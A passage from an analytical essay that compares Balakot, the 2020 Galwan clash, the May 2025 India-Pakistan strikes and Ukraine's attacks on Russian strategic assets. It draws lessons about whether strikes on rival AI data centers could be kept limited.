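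If the strike had killed hundreds, Pakistan could hardly have answered by bombing open ground. It had denied that the site was a camp, so it would have had to present the dead as students at a religious school. It might have tried to hide the deaths instead. Bisaria reports a theory in Islamabad that it did so by listing dead militants among the men it arrested in March, but the undamaged roofs and the local journalists who soon photographed the craters make that unlikely. More probably, Khan would have come under great pressure to kill Indians in return.

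Pakistan's bombing was a similar gamble. The bombs fell near military posts and an ammunition dump, and a small error could have killed dozens of soldiers. India had sent its air force into Pakistan after a militant group killed 40 people, and it would have found it harder to stop fighting if Pakistani jets had killed as many. India might also have escalated if an angrier crowd had killed Varthaman in the village where he landed. Gokhale had warned the American and British governments that India would escalate if Pakistan harmed him. Because he survived, Khan could release him as a concession, at little loss to Pakistan.

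Mass casualties would not necessarily have led to nuclear war. India did not attack Pakistan after the assault on its parliament in 2001 or the massacre in Mumbai in 2008, and both governments would still have had strong reasons to stop. But their options would have been worse, with missiles ready and each government perhaps believing that the other was preparing nuclear weapons.

A miss also mattered less at Balakot than it would in a strike on a data center. India wanted to punish JeM and show that it would strike inside Pakistan, and it could tell voters that it had done both even if every building was still standing. Bombs that missed a data center would do nothing to stop a rival's AI program.

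## The Galwan clash of 2020 and the rules against firearms

Indian and Chinese troops fought for about six hours in the Galwan valley on the night of 15–16 June 2020. At least 24 died, but nobody fired a gun. India and China had agreed in writing in 1996 not to open fire near their border. At Kargil and Balakot, by contrast, India and Pakistan had each set their own limits and hoped the other would recognize them.

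### The border accords

India and China fought a war over their Himalayan border in 1962 and have never agreed where it runs. The Line of Actual Control (LAC) separates the territory each holds, but nobody has marked it on the ground. In several places the armies disagree about where the line is, and both patrol the disputed land.

The Hindu traces the first border accord, which the two governments signed in September 1993, to a years-long stand-off at Sumdorong Chu. The accord, published by the Stimson Center as *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace along the Line of Actual Control* (1993), commits both sides not to use or threaten force. Soldiers who cross the line must go back as soon as the other side cautions them. Each country also promised to keep its forces near the line to a minimum, give notice of larger exercises and settle problems through meetings between border officers. Under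 one article, references to the line do not affect either country's claims, which made the accord easier for both to sign.

A second accord followed in 1996. Under its first article, "neither side shall use its military capability against the other side." Under Article VI, as Firstpost quotes it, neither side "shall open fire" within two kilometers of the line, and the same sentence bans hazardous chemicals, blasting, and hunting with guns or explosives. The article reads more like a safety rule for a tense frontier than a law of war, and it does not mention self-defense.

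Vision IAS (2024), an Indian exam-coaching site, counts five border agreements. A 2005 protocol set out how to apply the military measures of 1996, and a 2012 agreement created a working group for regular consultation.

ABC's *High stakes in the Himalayas* describes the convention against firearms as a way to avoid escalation between two nuclear-armed powers. It has since served that purpose, but the 1996 accord came two years before India's nuclear tests. The negotiators were probably thinking more about patrols shooting at each other by mistake than about nuclear war.

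### The fight on the ledge

Troops brawled at several points along the line in May 2020, and commanders then agreed to pull back. On 15 June Colonel Santosh Babu, who commanded an Indian infantry battalion, led a small party to Patrol Point 14. Indian officials told Reuters, in a report carried by The Wire, that he wanted to check whether the Chinese had withdrawn and taken down their structures as promised. They said Chinese soldiers attacked his party with iron rods and nail-studded clubs on a ledge barely four meters wide above the Galwan River. China's ambassador to India, Sun Weidong, said Indian troops had "suddenly and violently attacked" Chinese soldiers who had come to negotiate.

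Most of the detailed accounts come from Indian officials, and the accounts do not fully agree. ABC reports that the Indian patrol was trying to tear down the Chinese structures itself, which would help explain why a fight broke out. The nail-studded clubs suggest that the Chinese had prepared for a fight, but the evidence about who brought them also comes from Indian sources.

Babu fell into the river early in the fight. Indian sources told ThePrint that this enraged his men, who wrestled weapons from the Chinese and used them. Reinforcements arrived, and according to Banerjee in India's *Tribune*, there were more than 900 troops on each side. They fought in the dark and in near-freezing temperatures, at an altitude that Fortune (2020) puts at about 15,000 feet. Most of the dead had fallen from the ledge. ThePrint's sources said that about eight of the Indians died of hypothermia after landing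 in the water.

India's army announced three deaths on the afternoon of 16 June and raised the number to 20 that night. Another 76 Indians were hurt, and the Chinese held ten more until 18 June. China released no figure for its own casualties for eight months, which probably eased the pressure on both governments. Its army then honored five soldiers for their part in the clash. India Today NE's *Indian soldiers clash with Chinese PLA in Arunachal's Tawang* (2022) says all five had died, but China's official count is four dead and one injured. Indian claims range from 25 to 40 Chinese dead. The true number remains unknown, and India had a motive to exaggerate it while China had a motive to hide it.

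### Why nobody fired

Rahul Gandhi, an Indian opposition leader, demanded to know who had sent the soldiers "unarmed to martyrdom". Foreign minister S. Jaishankar replied on 18 June that the soldiers had carried guns. Onmanorama's *Indian troops on border duty carry arms* (2020) quotes him as saying that troops on border duty always carry arms, but that by long practice under the 1996 and 2005 agreements they do not use them in face-offs.

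Dawn's *Fists, stones and clubs* nevertheless describes Babu's party as unarmed. If the men had left their rifles behind, they could not have shown restraint by not firing. Jaishankar also had a political reason to insist that the government had not sent soldiers out defenseless. But his answer was awkward too, because it meant that armed men had watched their comrades die without shooting. Even if Babu's small party had no guns, hundreds of reinforcements joined a fight that lasted for hours. Either some of them had guns and did not fire, or both armies had left their guns behind on purpose, and in either case they would have been following the rule.

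The terrain may also have discouraged gunfire, since a soldier who fired in a crowded fight on a dark ledge could easily have hit his own side. But terrain does not explain why the armies had gone 45 years without shooting at each other along a border thousands of kilometers long. Nor does it explain the lack of gunfire in the next serious clash, in December 2022 near Tawang, in the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh. Some 600 Chinese soldiers took part, according to the report cited by India Today NE. TRT World's *Indian, Chinese troops suffer injuries in clash at disputed border* says the troops again fought hand to hand, suffered minor injuries and separated at once, and that the local commanders then met.

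The troops who fought at Galwan broke the accords' broad promises but obeyed the ban on opening fire. The accords forbade any use of force, yet men beat each other to death. The accords also required soldiers to return to their own side of the line, which is hard to enforce when the two armies disagree about where the line is. The ban on opening fire was much easier to follow, because a soldier could obey it without knowing exactly where the border was, and everyone on the ledge would have heard a shot. Schelling's reasoning about poison gas predicts this result, since two hostile armies can recognize a limit like "no shooting" but not one like "no excessive force."

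### What the rule did not prevent

The armies adapted to the ban on firearms by fighting with clubs and iron rods, and soldiers were still killed. A rule against one kind of weapon gives each side a reason to find the most effective weapon that is still allowed.

Within days of the clash, The Quint reported that India had changed its rules on the use of weapons along the line, and other press reports said that commanders could now order their troops to fire in extraordinary circumstances. On 7 September soldiers fired shots near the line for the first time in 45 years, and each government blamed the other, although Indian media also reported Indian warning shots on 30 August. None of these shots killed anyone, and when soldiers clashed near Tawang two years later, they again fought by hand. The practice of not using firearms survived this small breach, perhaps because a shot in the air let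 a frightened or angry unit break the rule without forcing the other side to reply.

Both governments also abandoned their promise to keep forces near the line to a minimum. Asianet Newsable's *China Cuts Army Deployment Along India Border As Ties Thaw* reports that each sent thousands of troops and heavy artillery. Hindustan Times' *Chinese troop deployment along LAC fell in 2025, says defence ministry report* (2026) cites an estimate that China eventually had more than 60,000 soldiers in the Ladakh sector alone. The ban kept one fight from becoming a gun battle, but the armies still assembled the means for a much larger war. A rule about face-offs between patrols would have been of little use in such a war.

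### App bans, disengagement and new face-offs

India responded to its soldiers' deaths by banning Chinese apps rather than attacking Chinese positions. It banned 59, including TikTok, on 29 June 2020, citing national security, and had banned more than 200 by the end of the year. Like Russia's sanctions on Turkey in 2015, the bans let the government show an angry public that it was punishing the other country without sending soldiers forward. They hurt Chinese companies but did not make China's army withdraw.

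That took more than four years of direct talks between the two countries, India having declined an American offer to mediate. Senior commanders held 23 rounds of talks in eastern Ladakh, according to The Indian Express' *India, China Corps Commanders hold talks in Arunachal Pradesh* (2026). The troops separated first at Galwan, Hot Springs and Pangong Lake. In October 2024 the governments agreed on patrols at the last two places, Depsang and Demchok. Anil Bhat, an Indian commentator, thinks skepticism about Chinese promises is justified but accepts that this agreement brought India real gains. He writes in *Sino-Indian transactions of territory and trade* (2026) that Indian troops regained access to four patrol points at Depsang that the Chinese had blocked. Critics he cites object that India is restoring normal relations before China has fully restored the positions of early 2020.

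India's defense ministry says China cut its deployment significantly in 2025. Hindustan Times takes the ministry's figures to mean 40,000 to 50,000 Chinese troops along the line and a similar number in training areas farther back. India calls its own deployment "robust".

Friction has since shifted east to Arunachal Pradesh. From late July 2026, the two armies faced off there near Asaphila and Taksing, where Chinese troops pitched tents, according to The Indian Express' *India-China LAC face-off* (2026). Indian defense sources said there had been no violence. In August the governments agreed to add two military hotlines and two meeting points for senior commanders, as Xinhua's *China-India boundary meeting reaches 8-point consensus* (2026) reports. Commanders met in September and again in November. The November talks lasted nearly ten days and dealt mainly with clearer rules of engagement,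 according to Indian Defense News' *India, China Commanders Hold Fresh Talks To Reduce Friction Along Arunachal LAC* (2026). Officers were thus still negotiating how their troops should behave 30 years after the 1996 accord. On 26 November, Outlook India's *China Says India Border 'Generally Stable'* (2026) reported that assessment from Beijing, along with its reminder that China does not recognize Arunachal Pradesh as Indian.

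### What a similar rule for data centers would need

The firearms ban had several advantages. The two governments had written it down, it was simple enough for any soldier to apply, and both sides could tell at once if someone broke it. Troops had also followed it through decades of face-offs, most of which ended without serious injury, so by 2020 each army had good reason to expect the other to comply. Neither government needed to break it, because neither thought a ledge above the Galwan River was worth a war.

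The United States and China have no similar agreement or shared practice limiting which weapons they would use against each other's AI data centers or which data centers they would attack.

The closest equivalent to the firearms ban would be a promise not to use explosives against data centers. Like "do not open fire", it would be short, and a breach would be obvious. States might still hack and sabotage each other's AI projects without firing missiles, much as soldiers at Galwan fought with clubs without firing their guns. But this promise would forbid even a bounded strike. The history of the firearms ban is some evidence that rivals can fight at a low level without escalating to more destructive weapons, but not that they could use those weapons and still keep the fight small.

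To keep a missile strike limited, the two sides would instead need a rule about how much force is allowed, which Schelling thought was much harder to settle on. A government would be very unlikely to sign a written agreement on how a rival may bomb its industry. In theory, the rule could develop without one if both sides kept repeated strikes within the same limits. But the first strike would come before any such practice existed, and a misunderstanding would do far more damage than one between two patrols.

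The ban on opening fire was once new, and governments could similarly prepare for limited strikes on data centers before a crisis. They could declare which sites they consider legitimate targets, keep the most advanced training runs away from ordinary commercial computing, and set up a channel for explaining an attack while it is under way. These measures would reduce the risk of misunderstanding. But an attacker that announced its targets would lose the advantage of surprise, and a government that separated its most advanced AI work from everything else would make itself easier to attack.

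Any agreement would also have to cover substitute forms of attack. If it banned missile strikes on data centers, an attacker could bomb the substation that powers them or send saboteurs to cut their cooling, and the two governments would argue about whether that broke the agreement. More seriously, under MAIM's assumptions the attacking state believes its survival is at stake, so it would have little reason to keep a promise about which weapons it will use.

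## The India–Pakistan strikes of May 2025

For four days in May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and hundreds of drones. India began with a deliberately limited strike, as it had at Balakot, but three nights later was hitting air bases across Pakistan. Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, reconstructed the fighting in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). He calls it a "near-war" because fewer than 200 people died, and political scientists generally define a war as having at least a thousand battle deaths. The paper came out less than three weeks after the ceasefire, and Indian officials have since revealed more about the last day.

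### From Pahalgam to the strikes of 7 May

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 civilians, most of them tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. Many witnesses said the gunmen had picked out Hindu men. India blamed Pakistan. Pakistan denied responsibility and asked for a neutral investigation (Gokce, 2026, *Pakistan, India mark 1 year of May cross-border conflict*). India released little evidence linking Pakistan to the attackers, but most foreign governments accepted the accusation because Pakistan had a long record of supporting militant groups.

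The next day India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement on how the two countries share their rivers. Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to divert the water as an act of war. Most observers expected India to use force as well. Pakistani officials closed religious schools in Kashmir and tried to evacuate other places India might bomb.

India attacked nine sites shortly after midnight on 7 May, five in Pakistani-held Kashmir and four in Pakistan's Punjab province. Its army hit the seven sites closest to Indian-held Kashmir with guided artillery shells and drones. Its air force hit the other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, with glide bombs and cruise missiles. Muridke has long been associated with the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, and Bahawalpur is the base of Jaish-e-Mohammed. India's military said Muridke was up to 25 kilometers from the border and Bahawalpur about 100.

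An Indian spokesperson called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory", and India hit no Pakistani military targets that night. India claimed to have killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said 40 civilians had died, 15 of them children. Clary doubts that many militants were still at the sites after two weeks of warning. He thinks India chose Muridke and Bahawalpur mainly to show that militants were no longer safe in the Pakistani heartland.

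### The air battle

Indian and Pakistani jets fought within hours of the strikes, each side firing from its own airspace. By mid-May Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets. By the anniversary in 2026, according to Gokce, it claimed seven: four French-made Rafales, a Mirage 2000, an Su-30 and a MiG-29. Clary found evidence for up to four losses, including wreckage that the *Washington Post* identified as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000. India has acknowledged losing aircraft but has never given a number.

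An American official told Reuters that Chinese-made J-10 fighters had helped shoot down the Indian jets, probably with long-range Chinese missiles. Ground-based missiles could also have brought them down, as could India's own air defenses, which destroyed an Indian helicopter in 2019.

India's restraint may have contributed to its losses. An air force would normally attack the enemy's air defenses first, but that would have killed Pakistani soldiers and undercut India's claim to be fighting only militants. An attacker that wanted to bomb only data centers would also have to choose between destroying the rival's radars first, which would make the attack much bigger, and leaving them working, which would risk losing more aircraft.

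Clary thinks the fighting could have ended that day, because India had punished the militant groups and Pakistan had shot down Indian aircraft in response. But Pakistani leaders apparently decided that the shootdowns were not enough to deter the next Indian attack.

### The drone exchanges

On the night of 7–8 May, Pakistan appears to have sent drones and missiles toward 15 places in northern and western India. Indian newspapers later reported that most of the drones were crude and that Pakistan used them to clutter radar screens and probe air defenses. They did little damage. Pakistan's military denied launching any such attack until the final night of the conflict.

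India replied on the morning of 8 May with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones, which circle over an area and dive into any radar they detect. India said it had disabled an air defense radar in Lahore and had responded "in the same domain, with the same intensity as Pakistan". But Pakistan's military had told the public that Pakistan had not attacked, so Pakistanis saw the drone strikes as new Indian aggression. Even those who believed India's account of the earlier raid could object that Pakistan had aimed at fairly small cities, while India had sent drones to Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest.

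The two countries repeated the exchange the following night. India again aimed at air defenses, and each radar it destroyed left Pakistan less able to stop a bigger attack. Pakistani officers could reasonably see the strikes as preparation for such an attack, even if Indian officers could call them proportionate.

### The attacks on air bases

Shortly after midnight on 10 May, Indian air defenses apparently intercepted a Pakistani Fatah-II short-range ballistic missile near Sirsa, about 130 kilometers from the border. At around 2:30 a.m. Pakistan time, Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, and the explosions woke people in nearby Islamabad. India attacked at least eleven sites in all, including seven air bases, several radars and a center for drone operations. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said India had wanted to strike "where it would hurt".

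It is unclear who escalated first that night. At about 1:45 a.m. Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had fired six missiles and that all of them had landed in India. Clary found no evidence for this odd claim. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for firing its own ballistic missiles, or may have misread signs of the coming Indian attack.

Satellite images confirm that India hit most of the air bases, cratering two runways and damaging large hangars, though none of the damage would have put a base out of action. According to Indian Defense News' *Operation Sindoor* (2026), India's defense ministry claimed in September 2026 that the air force had destroyed or damaged several F-16s in their hangars at Jacobabad, and that an S-400 air defense unit had shot down a Pakistani aircraft 314 kilometers away. Clary had earlier found no clear evidence that India hit any aircraft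 on the ground.

Pakistan fired Fatah missiles and larger attack drones, and claimed "major damages" at 15 Indian air bases. India admitted limited damage at four places. Satellite images show almost no damage, so most of the missiles probably missed or were shot down by Indian air defenses.

The fighting stopped that afternoon, when senior officers from the two armies agreed by telephone on a ceasefire that American officials had helped arrange. By then each side had attacked targets, or used weapons, that it had avoided on the first day.

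| Date | India's new step | Pakistan's new step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Cruise missiles and glide bombs against militant sites in Punjab | Long-range air-to-air missiles against Indian jets |
| 8 May | Drone attacks on air defense radars, including one in Lahore | Mass drone raids on northern and western India, which it denied |
| 9 May | More drone attacks on air defenses, but no new type of target | A second and perhaps larger drone raid |
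| 10 May | Missile strikes on air bases and command centers | Ballistic missiles and larger attack drones against air bases |

The missiles and drones may have caused fewer than half of the deaths. More than 50 people died along the Line of Control, where the armies shelled each other and nearby villages for four days. The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026) reports that India has named six military personnel who died.

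### What was new

In May 2025 India struck deeper in Pakistani Punjab than at any time since the 1971 war. India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, both for the first time. The two countries also used drones against each other on a larger scale than ever before. In 2019 India had avoided hitting Pakistan's army, and Pakistan said it had deliberately bombed open ground. In 2025 each government tried to damage the other's military bases.

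*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, from the London think tank BASIC, calls the clash the most severe confrontation between the two countries since 1971. That is true of the weapons used and how far the strikes reached, but far more soldiers died at Kargil.

Some limits held throughout. No crewed aircraft seems to have entered the other country's airspace, neither army tried to seize ground in Kashmir, and the two navies never fired. Clary attributes the first limit to fear of air defenses, so it is weak evidence that the governments were holding back. Cruise missiles let India attack deep inside Pakistan without risking the capture of another pilot. They also removed a practical obstacle that had kept earlier attacks small.

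### Nur Khan and the National Command Authority

Nur Khan hosts transport and refueling aircraft. It is in Chaklala, a large military district that also contains the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. This led some commentators to suspect that India was threatening Pakistan's ability to command its nuclear weapons.

Clary notes that the division's offices are more than a kilometer from the air base. He accepts that India knew how sensitive the area was, because Bharti paused a briefing to remind reporters that "Chaklala is Islamabad". But he thinks India was still "several doors away" from attacking the nuclear forces. It is harder to establish how Pakistan understood the strike. Indian media reported intercepted messages in which Pakistanis worried about further attacks on their command system, but many Indians would have liked that story to be true.

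At 7:30 that morning, Reuters, citing Pakistan's military, reported that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. By 10:30, Defense Minister Khawaja Asif had said no meeting was scheduled. Clary thinks Pakistan's leaders probably wanted more time to negotiate a ceasefire. The announcement may also have been meant to alarm Washington. Clary judges that India and Pakistan made fewer open nuclear signals than in many earlier crises.

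The intelligence that reached Washington before the attack on Nur Khan may be more important. CNN reported that American officials received "alarming intelligence" on the morning of 9 May, hours before the attack. Clary considers whether Pakistan was preparing its conventional ballistic missiles or had changed the readiness of its nuclear weapons. No public evidence shows which. If Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons, it began while India was still attacking only militant sites and air defenses, which India would not have considered close to a nuclear threat.

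In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the Pakistani researchers Nazir and Imtiaz describe an AI-generated recording that spread on social media after the strikes of 10 May. In it, a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. Nazir and Imtiaz think such fakes could easily have prolonged the conflict, but they offer no evidence that anyone in either government believed the recording, and commanders would have had better sources than social media.

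### What may have hit Kirana Hills

The Kirana Hills, about 10 kilometers north of Sargodha air base, have long been associated with Pakistan's nuclear program. After the strikes, Pakistani media showed smoke rising from the hills, and social media users claimed that India had hit a nuclear storage site and caused a radiation leak. Bharti denied that India had struck the hills. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said it knew of no leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. At least one of the videos being shared came from a different conflict.

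On 25 August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, who was India's most senior military officer during the fighting, partly revised this account. He said India had sent many loitering munitions, drones that search for a target and crash into it, to find radars around Sargodha. They can fly for about two hours and then come down wherever they are. DNA India's *Operation Sindoor* quotes him as saying that one of them "must have come and hit one of those hills". Zee News' *Kirana Hills mystery* adds that he supported Bharti's statement that India had not targeted the hills.

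Chauhan inferred what happened from how the weapon works and from pictures of smoke, so his account does not prove that a drone landed in the Kirana Hills. But it is compatible with both earlier denials, because a stray drone could have exploded on a hillside even if India had not targeted the hills and the IAEA was right that nothing leaked. Rediff's *Kirana Hills was likely hit during Op Sindoor* quotes Chauhan describing the hills as the place "where their nuclear facilities are". Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026) treats this as an embarrassing admission, because India had claimed not to know of any facility there.

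If he is right, India hit an area associated with Pakistan's nuclear arsenal without anyone deciding to do so. Pakistani officers who saw the smoke could not have known that the drone had run out of time. A government can restrict its list of targets and still hit something much more sensitive, particularly when it uses weapons that find their own targets.

### How much room the fighting revealed

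Dushyant Singh, a retired Indian lieutenant general, believes that the strikes moved India's red lines and showed that Delhi is ready to confront Pakistan's nuclear bluff (ETV Bharat, 2026, in Kannada). Considerable evidence supports his view. India would not let its pilots cross the Line of Control in 1999, but in 2025 it bombed an air base next to Pakistan's capital, and Pakistan responded with conventional weapons.

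India sent soldiers across the Line of Control in 2016 and jets in 2019. Chauhan similarly says that India chose drones and other low-flying weapons in 2025 partly because they would keep "the threshold of conflict low".

Nazir and Imtiaz draw the opposite lesson and argue that South Asia has no margin for error left. They cite an Indian officer's claim that an AI targeting system used in May was 94 percent accurate, which they take to mean that one strike in 17 might be wrong. They argue that a single mistaken hit on a missile that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads could have irreversible consequences. They also cite Zamir Akram, a Pakistani ambassador linked to the Strategic Plans Division, who warns that new technologies have entangled conventional and nuclear weapons and made escalation faster.

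Their arithmetic is too simple, because we can't tell from the officer's figure what counted as an error or how many errors people caught before firing. Chauhan's account of the stray drone is better evidence for their worry, since it involves an actual weapon and nuclear site.

Clary takes a position between the two. He thinks both governments chose their steps carefully and neither accidentally escalated far beyond what it intended. But they surprised each other several times, and by the last night neither could have been sure "whose turn it was" to retaliate. He expects future crises to be more severe. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, makes the same prediction in its title, but it also describes a significant expansion of conventional conflict below the nuclear threshold.

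These analysts mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what would have happened on a fifth day. Chauhan has given some idea of India's plans. He said that Pakistan telephoned at about 10 a.m. on 10 May to ask for talks. When the air chief then asked whether he should still strike Sargodha, Chauhan replied, "Go ahead", and asked for two more targets. The air force proposed Skardu, the town that had supplied Pakistan's troops at Kargil, but switched to Bholari air base when the weather turned bad. Chauhan said India's aim was to deliver the last strike. Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026) reports that India had planned further waves of attacks.

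A retired general has reason to make a popular operation sound bold, and Clary's chronology places these strikes with the others of the previous night. But if the general's account is accurate, the ceasefire depended on Pakistan accepting new attacks after it had asked to talk. Pakistani commanders could easily have concluded that India was using the talks as cover for more attacks.

The fighting showed that India and Pakistan could carry out more extensive conventional strikes without starting a nuclear war than most people would have assumed in 2019. It also showed how quickly those strikes could escalate, from militant compounds to air bases in about 72 hours. Nobody knows how much further the two countries could have escalated safely.

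India's attack of 7 May is the past case most like the limited strike that an attacker might plan against data centers. India used conventional weapons against a short list of targets, finished the same night and said it did not want to escalate. Pakistan retaliated anyway, and by 10 May India was attacking the military targets it had avoided three days earlier. The conflict stayed limited but went beyond the bounds India had set. A government planning to bomb a rival's data centers for one night would also need to plan for retaliation and further fighting over the following days.

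### Indian policy and Pakistan's rocket force since the ceasefire

On 12 May 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a tougher policy under which India would answer any future terrorist attack on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would treat governments that sponsor terrorism no differently from the terrorists. DNA India's *Op Sindoor anniversary* (2026) reports that a year later the Indian air force released a video declaring that "Operation Sindoor continues", using India's name for the strikes. Outlook India's *What India's Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) describes a government that now stresses deterrence and sees less room for talks.

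Singh wants India to respond much faster next time. In 2025 India waited 15 days, which gave Pakistan time to empty likely targets and foreign governments time to intervene. A faster response might catch more militants, but it would probably kill more people and leave less time to find out who was responsible for the original attack.

In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command to operate conventional missiles. Its ballistic missiles had achieved very little in May, and Clary had predicted that both countries would buy weapons to correct their failures. A separate command might help India distinguish a conventional launch from a nuclear one, but only if, in the few minutes before the missile landed, India could tell which command had fired it. A larger conventional missile force would also give Pakistan more ways to answer an Indian strike without using nuclear weapons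 and to continue a conflict that might otherwise have ended.

Modi's policy faced an early test in November 2025, when a car explosion near Delhi's Red Fort killed more than a dozen people. The Indian government called it terrorism but did not attack Pakistan. So the new policy does not seem to commit India to a military response to every terrorist attack, despite what its leaders say in speeches.

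On 18 July 2026 Indian troops exchanged fire for about two hours in the Rajouri sector of the Line of Control, but no wider fighting followed. *На участке линии разграничения Индии и Пакистана произошла перестрелка* (Куницына, 2026) reports that the Indian broadcaster NDTV called it the first major ceasefire violation since May 2025. Indian sources said the troops had stopped militants from crossing.

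Pakistan has also accused India of backing an attack, after insurgents in Balochistan province killed two Pakistani soldiers with armed drones in November 2026. The army said India had financed and equipped the insurgents. India has rejected similar charges in the past. Infobae's *Pakistán denunció un ataque con drones que mató a dos soldados* (2026) notes that diplomatic channels between the two countries are almost frozen. It also cites a count of about 60 drone attacks by armed groups in two Pakistani provinces in the first half of 2026, up from 13 in the same months of 2025. As small drones spread, Pakistan could suffer an attack it blames on India, just as India blamed Pakistan for Pahalgam.

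Indian-held Kashmir, where the last two crises began, has been unusually quiet. Kakkar, in *India: Residual Threat In J&K*, counts four deaths among the security forces there in 2026 by 22 November, which would make this the first year since 1989 with fewer than ten. She emphasizes arrests, the seizure of militants' property and the near collapse of local recruitment, though supporters of the May 2025 strikes could credit the strikes for the decline. She also notes intelligence warnings that hundreds of militants are waiting across the Line of Control.

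## Border targets compared with strategic assets in the homeland

In clashes since 1969, nuclear-armed states and their allies have mostly hit soldiers, outposts, camps and aircraft close to disputed territory or airspace. The Indian and Pakistani attacks on air bases in May 2025 were an exception. The last column of the table is a judgment about whether the target's owner could have kept defending itself without it.

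| Conflict | What the attackers hit | Distance from the disputed line | Importance to the owner's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sino-Soviet border, 1969 | Border troops and armored vehicles | On or near the border | Negligible |
| Kargil, 1999 | Mountain posts, a supply camp, Indian aircraft | Close to the Line of Control, on the Indian side | Low |
| Russia and NATO states since 2015 | A Russian bomber, an American drone, ground forces in Syria, stray drones | At a border, over the Black Sea or in a third country's war | Low |
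| Balakot, 2019 | Woods near a militant group's school, open ground near Indian posts, a fighter | Balakot is in mainland Pakistan; the rest was near the Line of Control | Low |
| Galwan, 2020 | Soldiers on foot | At the Line of Actual Control | Negligible |
| India–Pakistan, 7 May 2025 | Militant sites, Indian jets | Up to about 100 km inside Pakistan | Low |
| India–Pakistan, 8–10 May 2025 | Radars, air bases, a drone operations center | Deep inside both countries | Substantial |

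A target far from the border is not always important. India bombed mainland Pakistan in 2019, but it aimed at a militant group's school, which the Pakistani state could easily do without. The air bases it hit in 2025 were both far from the Line of Control and important, since a country that lost most of its air bases could hardly defend itself. Even so, India attacked them only after three days of fighting and left them repairable.

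The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites in 1969 but never attacked them. The attacks on strategic assets inside nuclear-armed states have come from states without nuclear weapons.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian early-warning radars

Russia relies on a network of large radars to detect incoming nuclear missiles in time to launch its own. On 22 May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked one of these sites at Armavir, near the Black Sea coast. A few days later they attacked another at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometers from Ukrainian-held territory. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir. At Orsk, the images showed signs of fire but no damage to the radar.

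Ukrainian officials said the radars tracked Ukrainian forces and weapons. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calculated that the radar at Armavir could cover only a small part of the war zone, including Crimea, and that the one at Orsk was too far away to help Russian forces in Ukraine. The American government believed the sites had played no part in the war and told Kyiv it was concerned.

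Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, argued that Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars had raised the risk of nuclear war, though he thought a nuclear response unlikely. He worried less about the lost radar coverage than about what Russian leaders might expect next. They might think that Ukraine would attack more radars, or that Washington had ordered the attacks to prepare for a nuclear war. A government that doubts it could see a first strike coming has more reason to launch its missiles on a false warning.

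Russia's nuclear doctrine at the time allowed it to use nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on its nuclear command and control system. Acton pointed out that Ukraine had just carried out such an attack. He advised taking the doctrine "seriously rather than literally", and thought Russia might raise its nuclear alert level before it would consider using a nuclear weapon. Russia did not publicly raise its alert level, but Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of failing to prevent the attacks.

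### The drone attack on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used drones to attack Russian bombers at their bases. The bombers can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia also uses them to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine. The SBU spent a year and a half preparing the operation, which it called Spiderweb. Trucks carried the drones close to the bases, and Meduza's *The impact of ‘Spiderweb’* (2025) concludes that operators thousands of kilometers away probably controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks.

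*Ukraine Attacks Strategic Bomber Bases in Russia* (Lorenz and Piotrowski, 2025) lists four bases. The farthest, Belaya in Siberia, is 4,300 kilometers from Ukraine. An attack on a fifth base failed when the truck carrying the drones exploded.

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely number destroyed at 12: seven Tu-95 bombers, four Tu-22 bombers and a cargo plane. American officials estimated "around 10", and Ukraine's General Staff later confirmed 11 bombers. Militarnyi's *Russia Lost 34% of Strategic Aviation in Spiderweb Operation* cites a NATO official who thought that 10 to 13 aircraft had been destroyed and at least 40 damaged. If the official is right, the SBU's claim is roughly correct for aircraft hit, but about three times too high for aircraft destroyed.

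Russia has not built a new Tu-95 since 1992, so these losses are permanent. Ukraine has continued the attacks. Antena 3's *De ceva vreme, Ucraina distruge „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei*, citing The Telegraph, reports that drones wrecked at least three more Tu-95s at the Engels-2 air base in July and August 2026, one of them reportedly a training aircraft.

The bombers were clearly strategic assets, but Russia could spare them. Meduza describes them as the weakest part of a nuclear force that also includes land-based and submarine-launched missiles. After the attack, Russia could still have destroyed any country that launched a nuclear attack on it.

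### Russia's revised doctrine and its response

Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024, between the attacks on the radars and the attack on the bombers. The new version lowered the stated threshold for nuclear use. It names a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across Russia's border as a possible trigger. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which was plainly a warning about Western aid to Ukraine.

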